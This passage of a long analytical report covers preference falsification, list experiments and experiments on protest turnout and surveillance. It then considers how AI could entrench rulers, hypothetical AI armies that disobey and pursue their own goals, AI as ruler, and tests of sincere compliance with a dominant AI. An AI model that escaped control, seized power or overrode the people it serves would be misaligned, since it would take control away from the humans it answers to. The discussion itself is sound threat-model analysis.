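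A list experiment could also try to measure thresholds. One group's list might include "I would join a protest if 1,000 people were already marching", and another's might say 100,000. This would endanger everyone involved, and Kurzman doubts that people know their own thresholds. The results would also be too imprecise. In Granovetter's crowd, a tiny change in one person's threshold was enough to stop the riot, but Blair and colleagues calculate that even with 3,000 respondents, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it is about 18 percentage points or more.

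## Experiments that change what people believe about others or about surveillance

Kuran's theory predicts what people will do if they learn that others agree with them, or if speaking becomes more dangerous. Researchers can test such predictions without measuring anyone's threshold by giving new information to a randomly chosen part of a group and comparing how those people and the rest behave.

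Each of these experiments tests one step between private opinion and the fall of a ruler, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

### What Saudi husbands thought of each other

By custom, Saudi husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take jobs. In early 2018, only 4 percent of young married men in a national survey had a wife working outside the home. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked whether men were reluctant to let their wives work because they misjudged other men's views on the matter.

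In an experiment in Riyadh, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 attended sessions of 30 people from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men could earn money by guessing how many others in the session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

The researchers then told half of the men the true number. At the end, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile service that matches women with jobs. The service was chosen by 23 percent of the men who had not heard the true number, and the share was 9 points higher among those who had. The increase came from men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21 percent to about 33, while learning the number made no difference to the rest.

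Giving up a gift card is a small sacrifice, so the researchers phoned the men three to five months later to ask whether their wives had looked for work. About 16 percent of the wives whose husbands had heard the true number had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. About 6 percent had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent. The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

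The news probably didn't work mainly by changing the men's own opinions, since the effect was the same when Bursztyn and colleagues left out the 65 men who had opposed women working. In a separate national survey of about 1,500 men, 82 percent agreed with the statement when asked directly and 80 percent agreed in a list experiment, so the men were not just saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear.

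The researchers also gave the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between phoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told a randomly chosen group of the women that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home. The share choosing the malls rose from 18 percent to 33 percent, and the share who turned up for that job rose from 15 percent to 26 percent.

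This is the best experimental evidence that people will act differently once they learn that others share their opinion. Censorship wasn't needed to keep the men misinformed about each other's views. A regional poll in 2010–11 had already found that 77 percent of Saudi men supported women working, and men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged that support most.

But the husbands had only their neighbours' disapproval to fear. The Saudi government was not against them, and its Human Resources Development Fund helped pay for the research. Learning that his neighbours approve of working women leaves a man with little to worry about, but under a dictator he would still have to fear the police after learning that his neighbours hate the regime's leader.

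The result may also depend on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely found the same underestimation of support for women working, but markedly different patterns on questions about how women's employment would affect the family.

Similar corrections have done much less on other subjects. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) covered 11 countries. People in every country underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, from about 8 percentage points in Indonesia to 21 in Brazil. Telling them the true figure had almost no effect. It may have made them slightly more willing to state their own opinion, by 0.05 standard deviations, but the margin of error includes zero.

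One possible reason appears in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), which reports on surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. They underestimated how many others supported climate action but overestimated how much others were doing. Learning the truth about others' support is therefore encouraging, but learning the truth about their actions is discouraging. Someone under a dictatorship could likewise learn that most people hate the ruler and that hardly any of them have done anything about it.

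### Support that rests on other people's support

In Kuran's theory, news that a ruler is unpopular lets people admit what they already thought, but the news could also change what they think. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these two effects using four surveys in Russia, two face to face and two online, between November 2020 and September 2021.

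Vladimir Putin's approval rating was then a little over 60 percent. That was high for most politicians but far below the 80 percent or more he had held for years after the annexation of Crimea, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as good or bad. They told one random group that about 67 percent of Russians supported Putin, a strong and stable majority. They told another that only about 67 percent supported him, a lower share than in recent years. A third group heard neither description. The researchers then asked people in all three groups whether they supported him.

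The unfavourable description lowered support by 6 to 11 points, depending on the survey. The favourable one had no clear effect in any survey.

The largest online survey followed the descriptions with a list experiment. Suppose that out of 100 people, 65 say they support Putin when asked directly, but only 55 really do. If the bad news only encouraged 8 of the 10 pretenders to be honest, the direct figure would fall to 57 and the list figure would stay at 55. If 8 of the real supporters gave up on him, both figures would fall by about 8. Buckley and colleagues found that the list figure fell by about as much as the direct one, and concluded that the change was mostly sincere.

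Artificial deflation distorts this result much less than it distorted estimates of Putin's overall popularity, because it affects the list answers of both the people who heard the bad news and those who did not. If people forget to count 15 percent of the politicians they support, an 8-point drop will look like a drop of about 7. Noise is a bigger problem, because list experiments are too imprecise to rule out that some of the people who abandoned Putin were dropping a pretence rather than changing their minds. Buckley and colleagues expect that many people's answers mix the two.

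They also considered whether respondents were trying to please the researchers. In that case the favourable description should also have worked, especially in an authoritarian country. They suggest that it failed because most Russians already thought Putin was popular. Their evidence for this is weak, since only about 42 percent of people in the poll they cite believed that a majority supported the president. For many of the others, the figure of 67 percent should have been good news about him. As they say, people may also pay more attention to bad news.

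Both descriptions contained the same number, so people were reacting to the suggestion that Putin was in decline. Some may have taken it as evidence that he was governing badly, and others may have wanted to agree with the majority. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In several polls in the 2000s, between 12 and 17 percent of respondents said they supported Putin because he had "the respect of people around me", though probably not everyone influenced this way would admit it.

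If the finding is right, a government can lose its support suddenly even if none of that support was false. Suppose that for every point by which people think the ruler's support has fallen, another b points of the public sincerely abandon him. A scandal costs him 10 points. When people hear about it he loses another 10b, then 10b², and so on, for a total of

10/(1 − b).

If b is 0.5, the ruler eventually loses 20 points from the scandal, and if b is 0.8, he loses 50. If b is 1 or more, the losses continue until he runs out of supporters who care what others think. A poll taken the day before the scandal, with everyone answering honestly, would have correctly shown that he was popular.

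Nobody knows the value of b in Russia. Buckley and colleagues did not measure how much their description lowered people's estimates of Putin's support, and they recorded only the immediate reaction to one sentence. They argue that support that depends on a leader's perceived popularity may collapse more abruptly than support based on fear or ideology. This is plausible, but it goes beyond what they tested. The same process could work in a ruler's favour. If Russians rallied to Putin after the invasion of Ukraine partly because others were doing so, their support could have been sincere and still have depended on the support of others.

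There are some signs that Russians' willingness to discuss the war depends on the opinions of people around them. Zvonovsky and Khodykin (2024), in *Between 'Spiral of Silence' and 'Jumping on the Bandwagon'*, asked 1,977 Russians by telephone whether they would discuss the war with a stranger on a train who held the opposite view. Among the war's supporters, 35 percent said they would, but only 9 percent of those whose friends, relatives and colleagues mostly opposed it said so. Among opponents, the share was 21 percent overall and 10 percent for those surrounded by supporters. Supporters were also much less willing when opinion around them was evenly split, while opponents were not.

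This was not an experiment, and people partly choose their company. Another group of researchers had a better test because they studied army recruits, who could not choose their roommates. According to PsyPost's *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds*, recruits randomly placed with supporters of authoritarian rule became more favourable to strongman leaders by the end of their training camp, and those placed with opponents became less so. But roommates also argue and share experiences, so the recruits may have been persuaded by what they heard and not simply by how many people believed it.

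### When a bigger march keeps people at home

An experiment in Hong Kong found that people were less likely to join a protest when they expected it to be larger, the opposite of what Granovetter and Kuran both predict.

Opponents of Chinese Communist rule marched in Hong Kong each year on 1 July, the anniversary of its return to China. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied the 2016 march in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019). A week before it, they asked students at one university whether they planned to march and how many of the study's other participants they thought would. About 17 percent planned to march or thought they probably would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks later they asked who had gone. 1,234 students completed the study.

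Students who had expected a figure below 17 percent learned that the march was more popular than they thought, and those who had expected a higher one learned the opposite. The student counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Students' earlier guess | Effect of the news on the turnout they expected | Marched without hearing the news | Marched after hearing the news |
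|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Up 4.5 points | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
| Too high | Down 9.5 points | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

In both groups, students who came to expect a bigger march were less likely to join it. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that expecting student turnout to be one percentage point higher lowered a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point. They warn against taking this number literally, because the news also changed how much turnout students expected from the rest of the city.

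The result depends on only 37 marchers. If three more of the 113 students in the bottom row had marched without hearing the news, the difference in that row would have shrunk from 6.4 points to 3.7, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in the top row is significant only at the 10 percent level. Still, the results from two separate groups support the same conclusion, and the researchers got similar results when they compared the real figures with 10,000 random reshufflings of who had heard the news.

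The study also relied on students' own reports of whether they had marched. That seems reasonable here, because the march had been peaceful, with no arrests in the following two weeks, and the students were very open about politics. Asked directly, 92 percent said they had an unfavourable view of the Chinese Communist Party, and a list experiment gave nearly the same figure. The only view they clearly hid was support for violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights. About 22 percent admitted to it, but the list experiment put the true share about 17 points higher.

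Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations, with suggestive evidence for each. One is that some students may have thought the march would achieve its purpose without them. Students who scored high on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, as one would expect if marching is a favour to others.

Others may have feared that a big march would provoke the police. Students thought a crackdown became more likely as a protest grew. Suppose the police arrest 500 people whenever they attack a march, and they attack one in ten marches of 1,000 people but four in five marches of 5,000. A marcher's risk of arrest is then 5 percent in the smaller march and 8 percent in the larger. If the police attacked every march, the larger one would be safer, with a 10 percent risk of arrest compared with 50 percent in the smaller.

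The third explanation is that joining a small march is stronger evidence of a person's commitment. The students who marched after learning that fewer others would come had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views than other marchers did, so they may have had more reason to prove their commitment.

If people generally behaved this way, protests would limit their own growth. With b at −0.55 in the formula used above, 10 extra marchers would discourage some of the others, and the crowd would grow by only about 6.5. But about half a million people had marched in Hong Kong in 2003, so this effect does not prevent enormous protests when people are angry enough.

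The experiment refutes the idea that a larger expected crowd always encourages people to join. It is much weaker evidence against Kuran's account of how dictatorships fall. The students knew that tens of thousands would march whatever they did, so none of them had to worry about marching alone. They also hardly hid their opposition to the Party, and had little to gain from learning that others shared it.

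For *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2022), Hager, Hensel and colleagues used Facebook to recruit likely protesters before two right-wing demonstrations in Germany and the left-wing protests against them. They gave people either a high or a low official forecast of turnout. A higher forecast for their own side made right-wing supporters less willing to go by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a typical supporter from the 50th percentile of willingness to about the 44th. It made left-wing supporters more willing by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a typical supporter to about the 57th. The forecast for the opposing side made no difference.

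Hager and colleagues think the left-wingers had closer ties to their movement, enjoyed the protests more and could expect most of society to approve. The right-wingers could expect a larger protest to bring them more scorn. The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

Hensel, Hermle and colleagues (2018), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, found the same pattern as in Hong Kong among volunteers for a major European party. When canvassers learned that they had underestimated how much their colleagues planned to do, they did less themselves. The researchers used data from the party's canvassing app as well as surveys, so the finding does not rest only on what the volunteers said.

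### A reminder that the government may be watching

The other main causal claim is that people keep quiet because they fear being watched. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested this claim in Kazakhstan in November 2023, nearly two years after the government suppressed mass protests and killed hundreds of people.

Karpa surveyed 5,025 people online. One random group read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, another read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a third read only the usual instructions. Everyone was then asked whether it was justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid Western sanctions, and for Russia to wage its war in Ukraine. They could choose "prefer not to answer". A harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week served as a check.

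The surveillance reminder raised the share of people who would not answer the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. Most of this came from the question about protest, where refusals rose from about 29 percent to about 33 percent. The effect on the question about the war was only marginally significant, and there was no clear effect on the sanctions question or the harmless one.

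Refusals to answer could also have distorted poll results. On the war, the reminder lowered the share who said it was not justified by about 4 points and raised the share who said it was justified by 1. A pollster who ignored the refusals would have seen approval of the war rise from 37 to 40 percent, while approval of protest slipped only from 45 to 44 percent. These shifts are small and may be partly chance, but they show that the same amount of self-censorship can bias one result and leave another almost unchanged.

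The reminder had far more effect on people who followed foreign media, about a third of the sample. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 among everyone else. Karpa suggests that people who follow foreign media know better which opinions are dangerous. But they were also much more willing to answer in general, and people who rely on domestic media may already have been keeping quiet. People with a university education did not react significantly more than others.

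Even a small average effect could matter if the people who follow foreign news would also be among the first to protest. Granovetter's hypothetical riot failed because one person with a low threshold was missing. But Karpa measured answers to a questionnaire, and we don't know whether people who skip a question about protest would also stay away from a protest.

The promise of privacy had no effect. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, but respondents may not have believed the promise. The survey paid them through their phone numbers. Kazakhstan requires every SIM card to be registered with an ID, so respondents who feared the government had little reason to trust a stranger's assurance about encryption.

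For the same reason, the 3.3 points are the effect of being reminded of surveillance, not of surveillance itself. Kazakhs in all three groups lived under a government that monitors social media and had once made people install software that could decrypt their internet traffic. Nearly a third of the people who got no reminder declined to answer each sensitive question, some out of fear and some for other reasons. The most frightened people may never have taken part. More than 28,000 started the survey, but fewer than one in five completed it and passed the quality checks.

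Karpa also counted only silence and so, as Shamaileh warned about such measures, would have missed anyone frightened enough to give a false answer.

### Why the results conflict

Some of these experiments told people what others thought, and some told them what others were going to do. Learning that others agree with you makes it safer to act on your opinion, as it did for the Saudi husbands. But if you hear that others are going to act, your own effort can also seem unnecessary, as it did to the canvassers. This distinction explains much of the disagreement between the results, but it doesn't explain why left-wing Germans were more willing to protest when they expected a crowd, or why people who learned that others cared about the climate hardly changed.

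It also matters whether people can benefit without acting themselves. A Saudi husband whose wife gets a job has the extra income whatever other husbands do, and he gets none from their wives' jobs. A student who stays at home, however, still gets democracy if the march succeeds. In Kuran's model people are more like the husband, because only those who speak honestly get the relief of doing so. Real protesters seem to have both kinds of motive. When Cantoni and colleagues asked 59 people why they had joined the 2017 march in Hong Kong, 28 said they believed it would bring political change, and 27 said that being politically active was an important part of who they were.

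Finally, Cantoni and colleagues expect larger crowds to discourage people from joining mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests. Where all protest is illegal, as in most of eastern Europe before 1989, they expect larger crowds to encourage people to join, because the police will attack protests of any size.

This is hard to apply to Leipzig in 1989. The Monday marches were part of a continuing series, which should have tempted people to stay home and let others march, but they were also illegal, which should have made people want company. Turnout roughly tripled in a week, so the desire for company may have been stronger. No experiment has confirmed this, and one would be hard to run ethically because researchers would have to encourage randomly chosen people to risk being shot.

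## Whether hidden opposition could still bring down a ruler equipped with AI

Every ruler in the historical cases needed other people to tell him what the public thought, arrest his opponents and keep the state running. AI already does part of this work and may eventually do most of it. The process that brought down the Shah might therefore fail against a ruler who has advanced AI, even if just as many people secretly opposed him.

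### What frightened people tell a ruler

A ruler who suppresses dissent makes it harder for his opponents to organise, but also harder for himself to know how many there are. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that authoritarian governments therefore run secret opinion polls and accept petitions. They want to learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public.

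In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI would let a government work out what its subjects wanted by collecting data on everything they said and did. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed. They argued that officials distort the figures their careers depend on, that a system learning from those figures will repeat the distortions, and that few people in an autocracy can safely point out the mistakes. Farrell later described these arguments as plausible but untested.

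The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a similar argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo and a Chinese company's software for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people suddenly write things they had kept to themselves. Giving it more censored posts barely improved its accuracy, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, whose users wrote more freely, improved it a good deal.

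Yang's result concerns software that recognises forbidden speech. Current language models were trained on uncensored text from all over the world, so they may have less trouble recognising such speech. But even an AI that understands every post perfectly can't tell whether the author meant it, just as it couldn't tell from the sign in the greengrocer's window whether he believed the slogan.

A ruler could measure the public mood without being right about each person. Suppose his software labels 80 percent of hostile people as hostile, and 20 percent of loyal people. If 40 percent of the public is hostile, it will label 44 percent of everyone. If he knows the two error rates, he can recover the true figure:

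(0.44 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40.

To learn the error rates, however, the ruler needs some people whose private opinions he already knows, and these will probably be people who were careless enough to reveal them. If everyone else hides their opinions so well that the software catches only half of the hostile, it will label 32 percent of the public as hostile. The same formula then gives him an estimate of 20 percent, half the true figure.

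Surveillance can also capture behaviour that people have not yet learned to falsify, such as private messages, but they learn quickly. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, notes that monitoring can silence the people who supply information, and in Kazakhstan merely reminding people of surveillance made them less willing to answer questions. Surveillance that people know about frightens them more but reveals less, so a ruler can't maximize both fear and information.

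AI may help more with the lies that officials tell a ruler. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression leads a dictator to choose loyal subordinates over competent ones, and so to make worse decisions. Software has no career to protect, and Molly Roberts, a political scientist interviewed in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, said that AI might let a government rely less on human agents with interests of their own. But local officials can tamper with the data that goes into the software, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, and the companies that sell it can exaggerate its accuracy. At best, AI would accurately summarize what the ruler's subjects were willing to show.

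### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI strengthens an autocrat comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial recognition. Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

Places with the most unrest tend to buy the most AI, so a simple comparison between places is misleading. The researchers therefore used weather, which affects how often people protest. They asked if weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more facial recognition.

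An increase of one standard deviation in police facial-recognition AI cut the effect of such weather by a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and surveillance cameras together cut it by half. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks, which suggests that the police systems were responsible, rather than more modern local government in general.

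Local governments choose how much AI to buy, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment, and the basic estimate for AI without cameras is only marginally significant. But other researchers located cameras in 8.2 million Chinese street-view images and also found fewer protests in cities with more facial recognition, especially where cameras were dense. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

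These findings are compatible with Yang's. A camera can help the police find someone who has protested, whatever he thinks, but searching a whole population for people who might protest is much harder. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99 percent accurate in a country where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so about 99 percent of its suspects would be innocent.

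Their conclusion that no amount of computing power can solve this problem goes too far. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people and 100 real threats, and AI could investigate all 200 cheaply. But such accuracy is doubtful if Kurzman is right that people themselves don't know when they would join a revolt. A ruler also may not care how many innocent people he arrests, although Anastasopoulos and Lian think that false accusations create new enemies and teach people that obedience won't keep them safe.

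A government could use AI to become much better at preventing protest without learning much about what people think. It might even mistake the lack of protest for support while opposition kept growing in private.

### Stopping the first dissenters

A cascade can't start if nobody sees the first dissenters. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) argues that protests depend on strangers recognizing one another as a movement, and that AI surveillance lets governments act before that happens. Police can identify on Saturday a protest planned for Sunday. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a March 2026 study that found at least 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-enabled city surveillance.

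Governments can sometimes stop a protest without arresting anyone. In 2022, depositors in the Chinese province of Henan wanted to travel to protest about their frozen savings. Local officials reportedly turned the health codes on their phones red, which barred them from travelling under the pandemic rules.

Censors can also block dissent in private messages between two people. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a man who used the messaging app WeChat to send a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping's remarks on living to 150. The message stayed on his computer but vanished from his phone, and his colleague never received it. If a censor hid the first broken window from Granovetter's crowd, the person with a threshold of 1 would not join the riot and might conclude that nobody else was angry.

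A ruler who relies on software to prevent a revolution has to succeed almost every time. Suppose that people make a series of attempts at protest, that any attempt the software misses would set off a cascade, and that its chance of catching each one does not depend on whether it caught the others.

| Share of attempts caught | Chance that at least one of 10 gets through | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through |
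|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts to protest are not independent. If years of arrests have left nobody willing to try, there may be no attempts to catch. But software that misses a new form of protest in one place will probably miss it everywhere. In November 2022, Chinese demonstrators against the pandemic lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Protests spread across several cities in a country with some of the most advanced surveillance in the world. Millions of people had the same grievance at the same time, so the demonstrators needed little of the organising that police could have detected.

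On 7 December the government, under economic strain as well as public pressure, announced a sweeping relaxation of the restrictions. It then detained or pressured some of the protesters. The protests had helped change a policy, but the Party remained in power.

Iran had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Many women went on breaking it, and the cameras did not prevent the protests of January 2026, which reached all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias rather than to technology, which means the regime still needed people who were willing to shoot.

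The protests in China and Iran show that AI surveillance has not made mass dissent impossible, but they are weaker evidence of what stronger systems could do. Roberts and Pan expect a continuing contest in which activists adapt and use the new tools too. Pan adds that AI produces much more text for a government to sort through, so it is unclear whether monitoring will become easier overall.

### When all humans hold 0.3 of the weight

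*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served human interests partly because they could not function without people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Soldiers may refuse an order, and a government that mistreats them or the communities they come from risks a coup. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

If AI did the work of taxpayers, officials and soldiers, a government would no longer have to worry about losing their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to existing states that live on oil money. Such a state can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. In an essay that Truex quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues that autocrats now need humans to carry out their orders,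 and that there are limits to how inhumane most humans are willing to be.

Kulveit and colleagues do not use Kuran's model, but their argument can be stated exactly in its terms. In the model, a revolution happens once the opposition holds more than 0.5 of the total influence. Suppose that AI systems loyal to the ruler hold 0.7 of the influence and all humans together hold 0.3. Even if every human joined the opposition, including the generals, it would hold only 0.3, and the ruler would stay in power.

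More generally, let h be the share of weight that humans hold, d the fraction of it that goes over to the opposition, and a the fraction of the AI systems' weight that does the same. The opposition's share is then

S = hd + (1 − h)a.

| Weight held by all humans (h) | Fraction of human weight needed if all AI obeys | Fraction of AI weight needed if all humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Over 50% | No AI exists in this case |
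| 0.8 | Over 62.5% | None |
| 0.6 | Over 83% | None |
| 0.5 | Even 100% falls just short | Any amount |
| 0.3 | Even 100% is too little | Over 29% |

AI would also make a cascade harder to start. In one of Kuran's imaginary societies, the government collapsed if people expected the opposition's share of the total weight to exceed 20%. A fifth of the population can reach that share when humans hold all the weight, but it would take two-thirds if humans held only 30% and the ruler's AI held the rest. The first dissenters would then be joining a much weaker side, even if they were just as unhappy as before.

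These weights are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. There is some evidence that AI can replace police officers. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition. But a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs, so the departments still needed people to work with the AI's output. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that citizens can lose leverage long before machines do everything, because institutions come to depend on them less.

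If the loss is gradual, people who hide their opposition may face a deadline they can't see. Suppose the human share of the weight falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 over ten years. It reaches 0.5 after seven and a half years, and from then on even a unanimous revolt would fail. If everyone were waiting for someone else to act first, they could miss their last chance without noticing.

### The people a ruler would still need

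AI runs on chips, electricity and cooling equipment, and for now people make and repair all of these. Kuran's model adds up the weights of different groups as if they were independent, which is misleading when one group can switch off another. Suppose 10,000 technicians in a country of 50 million keep the ruler's computers running. They are 0.02 percent of the population, but if the computers would fail within a week without them, the technicians have nearly as much power as the computers do.

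The comparison with oil states supports both the original argument and this objection. Iran depended largely on oil revenue to fund its government in 1978, and a strike by oil workers that autumn badly damaged the government.

But 10,000 technicians would be much easier for a ruler to pay and watch than the Shah's whole army was. Before walking out, each technician would also need to believe that the others would join. Their leverage would last only until machines could do the repairs.

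Repression still employs many people. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, reports that in Chinese censorship AI makes the first pass and humans decide ambiguous cases. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the total cost. He expects human oversight to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. However, AI has been improving fastest at tasks like judging ambiguous posts, so this could change soon.

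Ordinary citizens have less to bargain with than technicians or censors. Kulveit and colleagues note that even tax collection now relies on widespread voluntary compliance, because governments could not force everyone to pay. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would not need this compliance. In an economy run by machines, a general strike would mainly hurt the strikers. Crowds could still block roads or damage power lines, but the outcome would depend on force, and the ruler's AI might supply most of it.

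### AI that disobeys or fails

The calculation above assumed that the AI systems obey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. A state can threaten a person into complying or confessing, but not an autonomous AI agent, which also has no loyalty to the regime. Automation would also leave the state with more unemployed and disaffected citizens.

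A ruler doesn't have to threaten software he can retrain. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to appeal to such rulers because, if successfully controlled, they do not build up their own power or act on their own convictions as officials do. Methods for controlling AI are still unreliable, so a ruler who replaced his army with it would be taking a serious risk.

A ruler who relies on AI systems might get less warning of a revolt than one who relies on soldiers. Soldiers have different thresholds, so a few may refuse an order before the rest, which gives their commander some warning. Copies of the same AI model would probably respond to an order in much the same way. In the example where humans hold 0.3 of the weight, a revolt also needs 29 percent of the AI systems' weight. If all the systems ran on one model, the revolt might get almost none of their weight or almost all of it, and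 the ruler might not find out which until he gave the order.

If an AI army stopped obeying the ruler, the public would not necessarily benefit. An AI army that refused to fire on a crowd would have much the same effect as Bangladesh's army had when it refused in 2024. One that broke down for a day might give people a chance to act, if enough of them were ready. But an AI that disobeyed the ruler and pursued its own goals could leave people with a new ruler who was even harder to remove.

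### If the AI is the ruler

An AI ruler might have no human inner circle, whose members often bring dictators down. Mubarak's generals dropped him to save themselves, and reformers inside Hungary's ruling party negotiated its rule away. If the same AI also enforced its own orders, the public could not hope for enforcers to refuse them. The public would have more hope if several AI systems shared power and could turn against one another.

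People might still hide their opinions from an AI ruler, which would have as much difficulty discovering them as a human dictator would. How much this mattered would depend on what people could do to the AI. If it controlled its own power supply, factories and weapons, it could underestimate the opposition by half without being harmed.

In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no ruler to overthrow. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind their competitors. Elections may continue and politicians may stay in office, but neither has much influence over what happens. Opposition could be open and nearly unanimous, but no one's resignation would give protesters back control.

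An AI secure enough to ignore public opinion would have little reason to make people pretend to support it. Weber described a ruler in a similar position, who can drop even the claim to a right to rule. People might then criticise the AI freely without changing anything. If it did punish critics or demand displays of loyalty, that might be because it still needed something from people, who could threaten it by refusing.

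## How to judge whether people's compliance with a dominant AI is real

A dominant AI is a system or group of systems whose power people can't readily challenge. No AI rules a country, so nobody has studied how people behave under one, and any judgement about their compliance has to be inferred from how people have treated human rulers, employers and neighbours. This inference is uncertain, partly because people know roughly what a policeman or an informer can do, but may credit an AI with abilities it lacks or fail to notice ones it has.

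### What people already hide about AI

The most closely related current research concerns people who hide their use of AI at work or university. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. According to HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*, 57 percent had avoided revealing their AI use or had not been open about it. In a field experiment, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers competing for contract extensions on an online labour marketplace relied less on AI when an HR evaluator could see how much they used it. They feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

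Students also hide their use of AI. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 students about their own use and that of their peers. The reported figure was about 30 points lower for themselves than for their peers. As KQED points out, the students may have understated their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both. A list experiment in Vietnam, Nguyen and Goto's *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, put cheating with AI at almost three times the level students admitted when asked directly. Artificial deflation can't explain that result, though careless answers might.

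Almost all these people were hiding their use of AI, not their opposition to it. But *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) found office staff wary of sharing their opinions of AI as well as their experience with it. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a lecturer would not tell colleagues who "are in love with AI" about a failed experiment with it.

The lecturer was afraid of other people, and the worst likely penalty was awkwardness in the staff room. What people hide also depends on who is listening. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that employees might exaggerate their use of AI if their boss wants them to use it. None of this shows how people would treat an AI that could punish them. The people in these studies were also willing to confide in a researcher, but under a dominant AI they might not trust any researcher.

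### What real compliance would mean

Support for a dominant AI is real if people would choose it in a secret ballot that offered a workable alternative, without fear of what might happen afterwards.

The alternative offered in a vote on the AI matters because people may come to depend on it for electricity, food and medicine. Suppose 90 percent vote to keep the AI when the only other option is to switch it off the next morning, but only 40 percent do when the other option is a ten-year handover to an elected government. The first result mainly shows that people don't want to lose these services.

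Secrecy alone does not remove fear, since a ruler can punish a whole town for its result without knowing how anyone in it voted.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sets a higher standard for when it is enough to give people what they seem to want. People should have meaningful options and understand their consequences. They should also be able to refuse or leave, change their minds about what they want, and take part in governing the systems that shape their choices. This is a good standard for a society to aim at, but it is too strict as a test of sincerity, since plenty of voters sincerely support human governments whose policies they don't understand.

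### Six tests and how they fail

In principle, each test below could detect false support for a human ruler. A dominant AI could defeat a test by running it, or without doing anything if people believed it would discover their real views despite their precautions. The failures in the table are inferences, since nobody has tried these tests on such an AI.

| Test | Sign of real support | If the AI runs the test | If people think the AI sees through it |
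|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poll | Most people say they support the AI | It can invent the figures | Critics praise it |
| List experiment with a placebo list | The gap for the AI is no bigger than the gap for something harmless | It can alter the lists or the answers | Critics count the AI among the things they support |
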